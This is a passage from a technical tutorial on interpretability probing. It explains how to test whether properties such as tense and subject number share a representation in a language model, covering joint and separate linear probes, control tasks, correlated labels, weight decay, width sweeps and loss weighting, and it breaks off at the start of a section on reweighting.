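# Testing whether several properties share one representation, with joint and separate probes

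## What it means for two properties to share a representation

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, then transforms that list through a series of layers to produce an output. The list at a given layer is the network's representation of the input at that layer. In a large language model, this list has thousands of entries, few of which a person can interpret individually. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property of the input from the representation, without changing the network. If the probe does well on inputs that were not in its training data, the representation carries information about the property. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to 2015 studies of word vectors.

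The running example uses two properties of a sentence, the tense of its main verb and the number of its subject. In "The dogs chased the ball" the tense is past and the subject is plural. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) built a probing task for each property in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*. They took 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences from a corpus of books, and kept the verbs and nouns that give the answer from appearing in both sets. On vectors from a network trained to translate English into German, probes reached 90.5% for tense and 90.9% for subject number, where guessing gives 50%.

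Those probes were separate, one for each property, with no parameters in common. A joint probe learns both properties at once. It has a shared layer followed by a head for each property. In the linear case, the shared layer is a matrix B that maps a representation h with d entries to a shorter vector Bh with r entries, where r is the layer's width. The tense head computes a weighted sum of the entries of Bh and predicts "past" if the sum exceeds a threshold. The number head works the same way, with its own weights.

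Two properties can share a representation in at least four senses, and evidence for one sense may not establish the others. So even if a narrow joint probe predicts both properties as well as two separate probes do, the properties may not share a representation in every sense.

### Four meanings of "shared"

In the weakest sense, two properties share a representation when probes can recover both from the same vector. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, found this for tense and aspect (whether the verb presents an event as, say, ongoing or completed) in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. On a scale where 1 is perfect, linear probes scored above 0.9 for both properties at the first layer, and reached 1.0 for tense and 0.98 for aspect at their best layers.

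Sharing directions is a stronger condition. A linear probe depends only on the representation's components along certain directions, and two properties share directions when their probes use overlapping sets of them. Tense and aspect hardly share any. Klerings and colleagues estimated one direction from past to future and another from perfect to progressive, and the cosine similarity between them was 0.02, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) seem to mean something close to shared directions by "joint encoding", though they test for it by subtracting one category's average vector and probing again for another.

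Shared learning means that labels for one property make the other easier to learn. It depends on the probe and its training data as much as on the network. Suppose that tense labels have fixed the matrix B, and that subject number lies in the same directions. The number head then has r weights to learn instead of d, and should need fewer labelled sentences. With a very large number of labels, this advantage shrinks because a separate probe can find the right directions from the number labels alone. Shared directions can therefore produce no visible gain in accuracy, which is one reason to also measure codelength, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels.

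Shared use means that the network relies on the same directions for both properties when it computes its output. A probe result alone cannot establish this. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help with that task, since it never varied. Probes on one of these networks still recovered tense with 82.8% accuracy, against 82.9% when the training sentences had mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. In a related comparison on the same kind of network, starting with random vectors instead lowered accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%.

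To find out what a network uses, researchers have to change its activations and watch the output. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) did this with Pythia-70M, a small language model, in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*. They split its activations into features with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a representation as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Removing certain "plural" features from a plural subject made the model continue with a singular verb. But only some of the features that marked plural nouns affected the verb.

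Separate directions do not guarantee separate effects, either. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used sentences labelled for tense, voice, sentiment and domain, and found features that each tracked mostly one of these concepts. But amplifying the top feature for one concept often shifted several other concepts in the model's final layer. Amplifying two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, which indicates that the features did not interact.

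### Two properties with a coordinate each

Two properties can be encoded in the same vector without sharing any of its entries. For example, suppose a representation has two entries, h₁ and h₂, where h₁ is +1 for past tense and −1 for present, and h₂ is +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one.

| Sentence | h₁ (tense) | h₂ (number) | h₁ + ½h₂ | Balanced sample | Correlated sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
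| The dogs chased the ball | +1 | +1 | 1.5 | 250 | 450 |
| The dog chased the ball | +1 | −1 | 0.5 | 250 | 50 |
| The dogs chase the ball | −1 | +1 | −0.5 | 250 | 50 |
| The dog chases the ball | −1 | −1 | −1.5 | 250 | 450 |

A tense probe that uses only h₁ is always right, and so is a number probe that uses only h₂. The same vector encodes both properties, but in directions at right angles to each other. A joint probe of width 2 is also always right, because its shared layer can pass both entries through unchanged, so perfect joint accuracy at that width is not evidence that the properties share directions.

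At width 1, the shared layer must combine the two entries into one number, for example h₁ + ½h₂. A threshold at 0 still classifies tense perfectly. For subject number, the order along the line is singular, plural, singular, plural, so the best single threshold classifies only 75% of the balanced sample correctly. This drop in accuracy shows that the two properties use separate coordinates, but only because the head is linear. A nonlinear head could use three thresholds to classify subject number perfectly, and the properties would then appear to share a direction.

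Linear heads cannot read two independent yes/no properties perfectly from any single direction. Two thresholds on a line make at most three regions, but two yes/no properties have four combinations. Sharing is therefore usually a matter of degree, with properties using larger sets of directions that partly overlap.

### How correlated labels imitate sharing

In the correlated sample in the last column of the table, past tense mostly goes with plural subjects. The representation has not changed, but the width-1 probe's accuracy on subject number rises from 75% to 95%, with tense still at 100%, because the sentences it gets wrong are now rare. A researcher who saw only these figures might well report that the two properties share a direction.

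Correlation also distorts separate probes. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe may put weight on another property's entries even when each property has its own entries and those alone allow 100% accuracy. The proof covers probes that maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. If the other property separates the classes among those nearest examples, putting weight on its entries widens the margin. When a tense probe and a number probe tilt towards each other in this way, the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, which looks like shared directions. Correlation can just as easily look like shared learning, because the number label is then already a good guess at the tense.

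Drawing equal numbers of sentences from every combination of labels, in both the training and test data, removes the correlation. Balancing each property on its own is not enough. The correlated sample has 500 past and 500 present sentences, and 500 plural and 500 singular subjects, yet tense predicts number in 90% of the sentences. Kumar and colleagues use this share to measure correlation; for balanced labels, 50% means no correlation. Balancing the sample by cutting every group to the size of the smallest would leave 200 of the 1,000 sentences, and each additional yes/no property doubles the number of groups.

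Mueller and colleagues avoided the shortage by generating sentences from a grammar, which let them set the correlation between two concepts. Their probes' outputs tracked the true labels equally well up to a correlation of about 0.5, and worse beyond it. For two balanced yes/no labels, a correlation of 0.5 means the labels agree in 75% of sentences. Mild leftover correlation may therefore do little harm to accuracy, at least on simple generated text. It could still change the directions the probes learn, which this measure does not capture.

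Balancing two labels does not control for a third factor, such as sentence length, that is correlated with both. It also does not change what the network has already learned. If tense and number were correlated in the network's own training text, and the network came to encode them in common directions as a result, the sharing is real and should still appear in balanced data.

### Control tasks and selectivity

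A probe can also succeed by memorising. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), a study of image networks, the activations had far more dimensions than there were example images, and linear probes separated the training examples of all 148 tested concepts without error. Testing on new examples removes much of this problem but not all of it, because parts of the training inputs recur in new ones. For example, a probe that has memorised "dog" as a noun will also be right about "dog" in a new sentence.

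Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure the effect. For the task of tagging words with their part of speech, they gave each distinct word one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag in every sentence. The result is a control task: a probe can solve it only by identifying the word and memorising its arbitrary tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. On representations from ELMo, an early language model, Hewitt and Liang obtained these figures:

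| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes have nearly the same accuracy on the real task. The control task shows that the large nonlinear probe could have reached its score mostly by memorising, and that a narrow hidden layer limits how much such a probe can memorise.

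Tense and subject number are properties of whole sentences, which seldom recur, and Belinkov considers it less clear how to apply control tasks to such properties. One option is to shuffle the labels, as *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) did ten times for the question of which countries share a border. But fully shuffled labels contain nothing that carries over to new items, so even a powerful probe should score near chance on held-out data, and selectivity then adds little to plain accuracy. A control is more informative if it keeps whatever structure a probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this with states from different positions in a model's chain of reasoning. One of its controls gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same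 position. For tense, the equivalent would be a random label for each main verb, provided that the same verbs recur in the test set.

Control tasks assume that the representation has nothing to do with the random labels, so that any success comes from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption, after its own probe reached 74.48% on random tags although other tests had pointed to high selectivity. Hewitt and Liang had earlier found a related problem when the same linear probe had a selectivity of 26.0 on ELMo's first layer and 31.4 on its second, possibly because words are easier to identify from the first. Selectivity is therefore safest for comparing probes on the same representation.

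### Whether a decoded property is more than word associations

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. High selectivity doesn't show where the information comes from, however. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) reran published decoding studies with static word vectors instead of a language model's activations. A static vector summarises which other words a word tends to occur with, and it is the same in every sentence. Barenholtz represented each name or story by the average of its words' vectors.

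These averages explained roughly half of the variation in the coordinates of places and in the years in which historical figures died. They could also be used to distinguish descriptions of pain from matched controls and to identify emotions in stories written to avoid naming them. Llama-2-7B explained 87% of the variation for places and 78% for death years, but most of its advantage came from putting places in the right country and people in the right century, which richer word associations might also achieve. Barenholtz concludes that successful decoding cannot settle whether language models have internal models of the world.

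The same doubt applies to tense and number. In the tests by Conneau and colleagues, averaged word vectors reached 89.1% accuracy for tense and 82.1% for subject number, compared with 90.5% and 90.9% for the translation network. English sentences often repeat information, and in 95.2% of the tense test sentences, the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence. A single English verb ending can also mark both properties, as the ending of "chases" marks present tense and a singular subject. A joint probe might therefore find sharing that was already in the vocabulary.

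Barenholtz recommends reporting static vectors as a baseline on the same items, and adding items whose words suggest the wrong value of the property. For tense, an example would be "She says that they left and never wrote", where the main verb is in the present but the other two verbs are in the past.

### What each kind of test can reach

| Test | Meaning of "shared" within reach | Main condition |
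|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of separate probes on one representation | Shared vector | High selectivity; a static-vector baseline if the claim is about the network's own processing |
| Accuracy of a joint probe | Shared vector; shared directions only if the shared layer is narrower than the separate probes need together | Linear heads and balanced label combinations |
| Angles between separately trained probes | Shared directions | Balanced label combinations |
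| Codelength of a joint probe against separate probes | Shared learning | Balanced label combinations and probes of comparable capacity |
| Removing one property's directions, then probing for the other | Shared directions | The removal takes out only what it should |
| Changing directions inside the network, then observing its output | Shared use | The output is measured for both properties |

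## Setting up a fair comparison between joint and separate probes

A fair comparison needs two sets of probes that differ only in whether the properties share parameters. Suppose we have n sentences labeled for k properties. The sentences' representations are the rows of an n × d matrix X, and yᵢ is the column of labels for property i (for tense, +1 for past and −1 for present). A separate linear probe for property i is a column θᵢ of d weights, and its predictions are Xθᵢ.

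In the linear joint probe, the shared layer is a matrix B of size d by r (transposed from the previous section, so that it acts on rows). The head for property i is a column Aᵢ of r weights, and the predictions are XBAᵢ. With equal loss weights, training minimises the summed squared error:

f(A₁, …, Aₖ; B) = ‖XBA₁ − y₁‖² + … + ‖XBAₖ − yₖ‖²

This is the linear case of a model that Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020) analysed in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*. The product BAᵢ is a column of d weights, so the joint probe is equivalent to k linear probes whose weight columns must all be combinations of the same r columns of B. If that restriction doesn't rule out any choice of weights, the comparison cannot reveal shared directions.

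### Why a wide joint probe always matches the separate ones

When r is at least k, the restriction doesn't raise the minimum summed loss. Wu and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that the summed loss then has an optimum at which BAᵢ = θᵢ for every property, where θᵢ is the best separate solution.

No joint probe can have a lower summed loss than the separate probes, because each BAᵢ is a column of d weights and θᵢ already has the lowest loss of any such column for property i. A joint probe can match the separate probes if the first k columns of B are θ₁, …, θₖ, any remaining columns are zero, and each Aᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, since then BAᵢ = θᵢ.

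A joint probe of width 2 can therefore match the separate probes for tense and subject number on any representation. The same would hold for tense and a set of random labels. The argument doesn't depend on squared error, and Wu and colleagues extend it to linear classification and to shared layers with a simple nonlinearity, provided the layer has room for all the separate models.

The proposition also rules out any benefit from joint training at that optimum. With few tense labels, the separate tense probe overfits them, and a joint probe of width 2 can overfit in exactly the same way. However, when d exceeds the number of sentences, as is common with large models, many weight columns fit the training labels perfectly, and joint training may settle on different ones from separate training. A difference on new sentences could then come from the training procedure rather than from any overlap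 between the properties.

### How weight decay couples the properties anyway

Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, is a common default in training. In a joint probe it usually applies to B and the heads separately, as (λ/2)(‖B‖² + ‖A‖²), where A has columns A₁, …, Aₖ and λ sets the strength. This penalty favours solutions that share directions, even when the layer is wide.

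To see why, let W = BA be the matrix of all k weight columns. Its singular value decomposition is W = USVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular unit columns and S holds the singular values, which measure how much W extends along each direction. Their sum is the nuclear norm ‖W‖\*. As Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) set out in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, any pair of factors satisfies

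‖W‖\* = trace(UᵀBAV) ≤ ‖B‖ ‖A‖ ≤ ½(‖B‖² + ‖A‖²)

Setting B = U√S and A = √S Vᵀ turns both inequalities into equalities. So the smallest possible value of ½(‖B‖² + ‖A‖²) is the nuclear norm of the product W, as long as the layer's width is at least the rank of W. *A Distributed Frank-Wolfe Framework for Learning Low-Rank Matrices with the Trace Norm* (2017) describes limiting this norm as a standard way to make the predictors for several tasks share a subspace. Leaving weight decay on therefore, in effect, encourages a shared subspace in the joint probe only.

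If two separate solutions have length 1 and cosine c between them, the singular values of W are √(1+|c|) and √(1−|c|). The nuclear norm is therefore 2 when the solutions are at right angles, 1.90 when c = 0.6 and 1.41 when they coincide. Ordinary weight decay on two separate probes, by contrast, applies the same penalty at every angle.

The effect on the learned directions can be large. Kobayashi and colleagues solved the case of whitened inputs, which have been transformed to have the same variance in every direction and no correlation between directions. Training with the penalty lowers each singular value by λ, or sets it to zero if it was smaller than λ. With c = 0.6 and λ = 0.3, the singular values fall from 1.26 and 0.63 to 0.96 and 0.33, which raises the cosine between the learned weight columns from 0.6 to 0.79. With c = 0.95, the second singular value is only 0.22 and becomes zero,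 so both properties use a single direction, however wide the layer is. Separate probes with the same λ would shrink without changing the angle between them.

If the two solutions are exactly at right angles, the singular values are equal and shrink together, so the angle stays the same. Weight decay exaggerates existing overlap rather than creating it, but that overlap may come from correlated labels. Stopping training early doesn't reliably avoid this, because Kobayashi and colleagues proved that the gap between the two penalties closes exponentially fast during idealised training.

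A simple fix is to penalise each product BAᵢ, with a term (λ/2)‖BAᵢ‖², instead of the factors B and Aᵢ. Only the width can then couple the properties, and at width k the joint probe has the same optimum as separate probes with ordinary weight decay.

### Sweeping the width

A wide joint probe always matches the separate probes, so only narrow joint probes can show whether the properties share a representation. A fair comparison therefore involves training the joint probe at every width from 1 up to the point where sharing is no longer necessary, and plotting its loss on held-out sentences against width.

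What to expect at width 1 follows from a short calculation. Suppose the inputs are whitened and the two separate solutions θ₁ and θ₂ have length 1 and cosine c. The signal for each property, Xθᵢ, then has variance 1. A shared layer of width 1 has a single direction b, which can also have length 1 because the heads can rescale it. The best head for property i captures a share (b·θᵢ)² of that property's variance. With equal loss weights, training therefore maximises

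(b·θ₁)² + (b·θ₂)² = bᵀ(θ₁θ₁ᵀ + θ₂θ₂ᵀ)b

The maximum is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix in brackets. Multiplying that matrix by θ₁ + θ₂ gives (1+c)(θ₁ + θ₂), and multiplying it by θ₁ − θ₂ gives (1−c)(θ₁ − θ₂), so the largest eigenvalue is 1+|c|. The best direction lies halfway between the two solutions, after reversing one of them if c is negative. By symmetry, each property gets half of the total, or (1+|c|)/2.

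| Cosine c | Angle between solutions | Signal captured per property at width 1 | Accuracy per property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 50% (on average) | 75% (on average) |
| 0.6 | 53° | 80% | 85% |
| 0.95 | 18° | 97.5% | 95% |
| 1 | 0° | 100% | 100% |

The accuracies assume that the inputs are normally distributed and that the separate probes predict the labels perfectly. At c = 0, every direction in the plane of the two solutions gives the same total loss, so the layer may fit one property fully and the other not at all, or fit both partially. Small changes in the data or the loss weights can determine which of these happens, so researchers should report each property's loss as well as the total.

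The natural baseline for width 1 is a layer used for only one of the two properties. It captures 1 of the 2 units of signal, while the best shared direction captures 1+|c|, so the gain from sharing is |c|. At c = 0.6, each property still loses a fifth of its signal along the shared direction. A researcher who tested only whether the narrow joint probe equals the separate probes would therefore conclude that there is no sharing, even though the two solutions overlap considerably.

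The shape of the curve of loss against width is more informative when there are more properties. On whitened inputs, the extra loss at width r is the sum of the squares of all but the r largest singular values of the solution matrix. The table gives this extra loss for four properties with solutions of length 1.

| Arrangement of the four solutions | Width 0 | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
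|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at right angles | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Every pair at cosine 0.6 | 4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Two identical pairs, at right angles to each other | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the curve falls in a straight line to width 4, the properties share no directions. Wu and colleagues derive an error of k − r for this case. A steep first drop followed by a slow decline indicates one common direction plus a part specific to each property. If the curve reaches the level of the separate probes early and stays there, all the properties fit in a smaller common subspace. On real data the curve is noisy, so "reaching the level" has to mean coming within the spread between repeated runs.

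### What the cosine measures after whitening

Whitening turns c into the correlation between the two probes' outputs across the sentences. This is an advantage because the raw cosine depends on the coordinates in which a network stores its representation. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, proved that two networks with identical output scores can have different final-layer representations, but that under standard conditions an invertible linear map (plus a constant shift, if the output layer has biases) turns one representation into the other. Such a map can change the raw cosine between two probes, but it doesn't change their outputs or the correlation between them.

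The disadvantage is that correlated labels now affect c directly. In the correlated sample of the previous section, tense and number each had their own coordinate, but their labels agreed in 90% of sentences, which gives a correlation of 0.8. A width-1 layer would therefore capture 90% of each signal. Researchers should balance the label combinations before they whiten the inputs and run the sweep.

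The calculation also assumes that both properties have the same inputs. Wu and colleagues simulated two tasks whose solutions had a cosine similarity of about 0.96. Joint training helped the target task when the inputs for both tasks varied most in the same directions, but when they varied most in different directions, it hurt the target task until the other task had enough data. Labelling the same sentences for every property avoids this problem.

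### Properties with many classes

A yes/no property needs one direction. A property with C classes has a head with C columns, one for each class score. Only the differences between scores affect the prediction, so C − 1 dimensions are always enough. Proposition 1 then applies whenever the number of dimensions is at least the sum of these numbers over all the properties. For a 45-tag part-of-speech property and one yes/no property, the sum is 44 + 1 = 45.

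In practice, the necessary width is often much smaller. Hewitt and Liang limited the width of their linear part-of-speech probe by splitting its weight matrix into two factors. Limiting the width to 10 lowered part-of-speech accuracy by only 0.2 points, to 97.0%, and lowered control-task accuracy by about 7 points. If a joint probe for part of speech and a yes/no property matched the separate probes at width 11, that would not be evidence of sharing, even though 11 is far below 45, because the separate probes together need only about 10 + 1 dimensions.

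The researcher should first sweep the width of each separate probe, then compare the sum of the widths they need with the width the joint probe needs. Very narrow layers can also make some classes impossible to predict. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) illustrates this with four classes in two dimensions. If the weights for one class lie inside the triangle formed by the weights for the other three, and the scores have no added constants, some other class always scores at least as high. Such classes are rare in practice, but it is worth checking that a narrow probe predicts every class at least sometimes.

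Wu and colleagues compared widths in this way for six sentence-classification tasks, though they trained whole networks rather than probes on a frozen one. The best widths for the separate networks added up to 1,205. The best joint network had a width of 100 and a higher average accuracy, 85.1% against 82.6%, but it did worse on two tasks, including classifying questions by type, where accuracy fell from 85.7% to 78.7%. The largest gains came on two sets of film-review sentences, one of which contains relabelled sentences from the other. Unless the two sets were split in the same way, the joint network may have trained on some of its own test sentences. To avoid this overlap, each sentence should be in the training set for every property or for none.

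### What to hold equal

**Training examples and labels.** Each separate probe should train on the same sentences and labels that the joint probe receives for that property. The shared layer still gets k labels for each sentence, which can act like a larger sample. In a 1994 paper on training networks for several tasks at once, Caruana called this effect data amplification. If two noisy sets of labels depend on a common feature, learning both gives a better estimate of that feature. This is a real form of shared learning, but if the tense labels and the number labels come from different sentences, the joint probe also sees twice as many inputs. It is then hard to tell whether its advantage comes from the common feature or the extra sentences.

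The amount of training data can also affect the comparison. Hewitt and Liang found that cutting the training set to 10% or 1% of its full size could raise the selectivity of part-of-speech probes, apparently because the real task needs fewer examples than the memorising task. Running the sweep at several training sizes shows whether any advantage for the joint probe shrinks as labels become plentiful, as one would expect if the advantage came from shared learning.

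**Parameters.** A joint probe has dr + rk weights, but r² of them are redundant, since multiplying B by an invertible matrix and the heads by its inverse leaves the predictions unchanged. That leaves r(d + k − r) free weights. For two yes/no properties and a representation with 4,096 entries, the joint probe has 4,097 free weights at width 1 and 8,192 at width 2, the same number as two separate linear probes. The width-1 probe has about half as many, so it tends to overfit less. With few or noisy labels, it may do better than the separate probes on new sentences even if the properties have nothing in common. For nonlinear probes, the hidden layers of the separate probes should together have as many units as the joint probe's hidden layer.

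**Tuning effort.** In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) trained 50 probes with randomly chosen settings for every estimate and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. A joint probe given 50 attempts would have an unfair advantage over separate probes given one each. With equal numbers of attempts, the separate probes still have a small advantage, because their settings can differ between properties while the joint probe must use the same settings for all of them. The search should include regularisation strength. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) chose it by cross-validation for each linear probe in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, which tested whether probes for correct answers carry over between tasks, and they averaged their results over five runs.

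A separate linear probe with weight decay has a single optimum, so its starting weights hardly matter. The joint probe multiplies two sets of weights, so different starting weights can lead to different solutions. The researcher should train both kinds of probe with the same random seeds and data splits, and report the average and spread for each rather than compare the best joint run with a typical separate one.

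### Pairing a real property with a control task

Even with all of this matched, joint training could help for reasons unrelated to the second property. In a 1997 paper, Caruana raised the possibility that extra tasks might improve learning even when they are irrelevant to the main one, and ran a test that ruled this out for the networks he used. The equivalent test for probes is to train a joint probe on a real property and a control task. For tense, the control task could be predicting a random label for each main verb, as in the previous section.

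If tense improves as much when trained jointly with the control task as with subject number, the improvement is probably a side effect of joint training, such as weaker overfitting. Pairing tense with the control task also gives an empirical "no sharing" curve for the width sweep. For example, if the joint probe at width 1 loses half of its total signal with the control task but only a fifth with subject number, the difference is evidence that tense and number overlap.

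One random labelling can correlate with tense by chance, so the control should use several. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used ten shuffles across three model seeds for its single-property controls, with the same probe capacity and training budget as for the real labels. On the task of tracking whether a count is odd or even, average control accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%.

The control partner is not entirely neutral, however. In *Probing via Prompting*, accuracy on control tasks dropped substantially when the network's weights were random. The control partner will compete for directions that identify words, which a tense probe may also need. Its loss may also stay higher than a real property's would, giving it more influence on the shared layer, depending on the loss weights.

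### What changes with a nonlinear shared layer

The discussion so far has assumed a linear shared layer, which can select and combine directions that the network already has. A nonlinear layer can compute new features, which a researcher may then mistake for features computed by the network.

Suppose again that tense and number each have their own coordinate. A nonlinear shared layer can learn four units, one for each combination: past plural, past singular, present plural and present singular. The tense head adds up the two "past" units, and the number head adds up the two "plural" units. Both heads then depend on the "past plural" unit, which the probe built from two unrelated coordinates, so the probe seems to have found a common feature that the network doesn't have.

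A nonlinear shared layer also makes the width sweep much less informative. If the heads are nonlinear too, any set of properties can appear to fit in one dimension, as tense and number did in the two-coordinate example. Linear heads prevent this compression for independent yes/no properties, but not for properties with many classes. For example, the nonlinear layer can arrange 45 tags around a circle, and a linear head can then separate them all using only two dimensions.

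Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the general problem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They studied a method that matches a network's internal states to the variables of a simple algorithm and checks the match by swapping states between inputs. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, every network matches every algorithm if the matching function can be any nonlinear function. In experiments, they perfectly matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for a grammatical task. As the models trained, simpler functions were enough for a perfect match, which suggests that the function's complexity is informative even when its accuracy is not.

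Linear probes have the opposite weakness, since they miss whatever a network encodes nonlinearly. Lee and Kondor recommend polynomial probes as a middle course. They proved that a family of probes must consist of all polynomials up to some degree if it has a fixed, finite number of coefficients that enter linearly and does not depend on which coordinates the network uses. Linear probes are the degree-1 case. On a task that required comparing two words for agreement, simple degree-2 probes improved on linear ones by 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points (on a measure where 50% is chance) across several sizes of the Pythia language model. A linear test could therefore miss a property of this kind, along with any sharing that involves it.

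### How powerful a probe should be

Researchers disagree about whether to limit probes at all. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues argue that they should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between a property T and the representation R, which is the reduction in uncertainty about T from knowing R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

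Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the representation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average loss in bits equals H(T | R) plus a non-negative term for the probe's own error. Subtracting this loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, there is no difference between the probe learning the task and the representation encoding the property.

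The same paper contains the main objection to using this approach here. If every sentence has its own distinct representation, the representation contains exactly as much information about the property as the sentence does, so a perfect probe would measure a fact about language and not about the network. If the sentence determines both tense and number, perfect joint and separate probes would all have zero loss, and the comparison would come out equal for every network. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues accept that people who prefer simple probes may be interested in how easily a property can be extracted, and call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, replied that the distinction between a rich representation and a probe that learned the task is also valid in information-theoretic terms.

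Simplicity alone is also a poor criterion. In *Pareto Probing* (2020), Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues showed that if only very simple probes counted, the best representation for part-of-speech labelling would often be a plain list of word identities. They propose reporting the whole trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. A probe is on the Pareto frontier if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and two representations can be compared by their frontiers. For each combination of language, representation and task, they trained 50 nonlinear probes and 100 linear ones. Half of the linear probes had varying limits on the width, and the other half had varying penalties on the nuclear norm.

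On part-of-speech labelling in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, static word vectors and word identities gave higher accuracy than BERT, a widely used language model, at every level of probe complexity, as measured by the nuclear norm. Only a harder task, reconstructing the grammatical tree of a sentence, clearly separated the representations. On a score summarising the whole frontier of accuracy against complexity, BERT reached 0.57 in English and static vectors 0.40. The findings also depended on how complexity was measured.

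The width sweep is a trade-off curve of this kind, with width as the measure of complexity. To compare joint with separate probes, one can plot both against total width, counting two separate probes of width 1 as width 2. If the properties share directions, the joint curve lies below the separate one at narrow widths. For tense and number, a linear sweep is the better starting point, since linear probes already predict both well. A nonlinear sweep is a useful second check if the extra power does not make the unrelated properties in its control pair appear to share a representation.

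## Choosing the loss weights

Training a joint probe means minimising a single number, so the researcher has to decide how much each property's loss counts towards it. The comparisons so far counted all losses equally. With loss weights α₁, …, αₖ, the linear joint probe minimises

f(A₁, …, Aₖ; B) = α₁‖XBA₁ − y₁‖² + … + αₖ‖XBAₖ − yₖ‖²

Each head appears in only one term of the loss, so the best head for a given B doesn't depend on the weights. The weights affect the probe only through B. If the layer is too narrow for all the properties, the weights determine which ones it fits well, and an unlucky choice can hide sharing that a different choice would show.

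### What the weights do to the shared layer

Wu and colleagues solved for the best B when all the properties have the same inputs. Let X = UDVᵀ be the singular value decomposition of the inputs. Their Proposition 3 covers widths r up to the number of properties. Take the r leading eigenvectors of the matrix

α₁Uᵀy₁y₁ᵀU + … + αₖUᵀyₖyₖᵀU

and make them the columns of a matrix Qᵣ. The columns of the best B then span the same space as the columns of VD⁻¹Qᵣ. Wu and colleagues also proved that every local minimum of this loss is a global one, so in the linear case training cannot get stuck in a worse solution.

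On whitened inputs, D is a multiple of the identity, so B spans the r leading eigenvectors of α₁θ₁θ₁ᵀ + … + αₖθₖθₖᵀ, where θᵢ is the separate solution for property i. At width 1, the layer keeps only the leading eigenvector. For two unit-length solutions with cosine c and weights w and 1 − w, the largest eigenvalue is ½(1 + √(1 − 4w(1−w)(1−c²))). The table gives the percentage of each property's signal that the layer captures, with tense first and subject number second.

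| Weight on tense | Cosine 0 | Cosine 0.6 | Cosine 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50 / 50 (on average) | 80.0 / 80.0 | 97.5 / 97.5 |
| 0.51 | 100 / 0 | 81.1 / 78.9 | 97.6 / 97.4 |
| 0.60 | 100 / 0 | 89.3 / 68.7 | 98.4 / 96.4 |
| 0.80 | 100 / 0 | 98.4 / 48.4 | 99.6 / 93.6 |
| 0.90 | 100 / 0 | 99.7 / 41.3 | 99.9 / 92.0 |

At cosine 0, the eigenvectors are the two solutions and the eigenvalues are their weights, so the layer represents only the property with the larger weight, even if the weights are 0.51 and 0.49. At cosine 0.6, giving subject number a weight of 0.2 and the other property 0.8 preserves 48% of subject number's signal, compared with 80% under equal weights. With normally distributed inputs, this lowers its accuracy from 85% to about 75%, which is the average accuracy for two properties with nothing in common. A researcher who looked only at subject number could easily miss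 the overlap.

When the layer is at least as wide as the number of properties, it can hold all the separate solutions (Proposition 1 in the previous section). Every loss term can then reach its own minimum, so any positive weights lead to the same predictions. Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* by noting that the Pareto front of a wide layer is a single point. The Pareto front is the set of results in which no property's loss can fall without another's rising.

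This holds only at the optimum and without regularisation. If training includes the penalty (λ/2)‖BAᵢ‖² for each property, giving a property the weight αᵢ is equivalent to leaving its loss unweighted and changing its penalty strength to λ/αᵢ. With weights of 0.8 for tense and 0.2 for subject number, subject number is regularised four times as strongly as tense, at any width. Multiplying each penalty by αᵢ removes this effect. Stopping gradient descent early causes a similar problem, because the probe learns a property with a small weight more slowly.

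### Reweighting by singular value decomposition

Wu and colleagues turned Proposition 3 into an algorithm for choosing weights when some labels are noisy. It has three steps:

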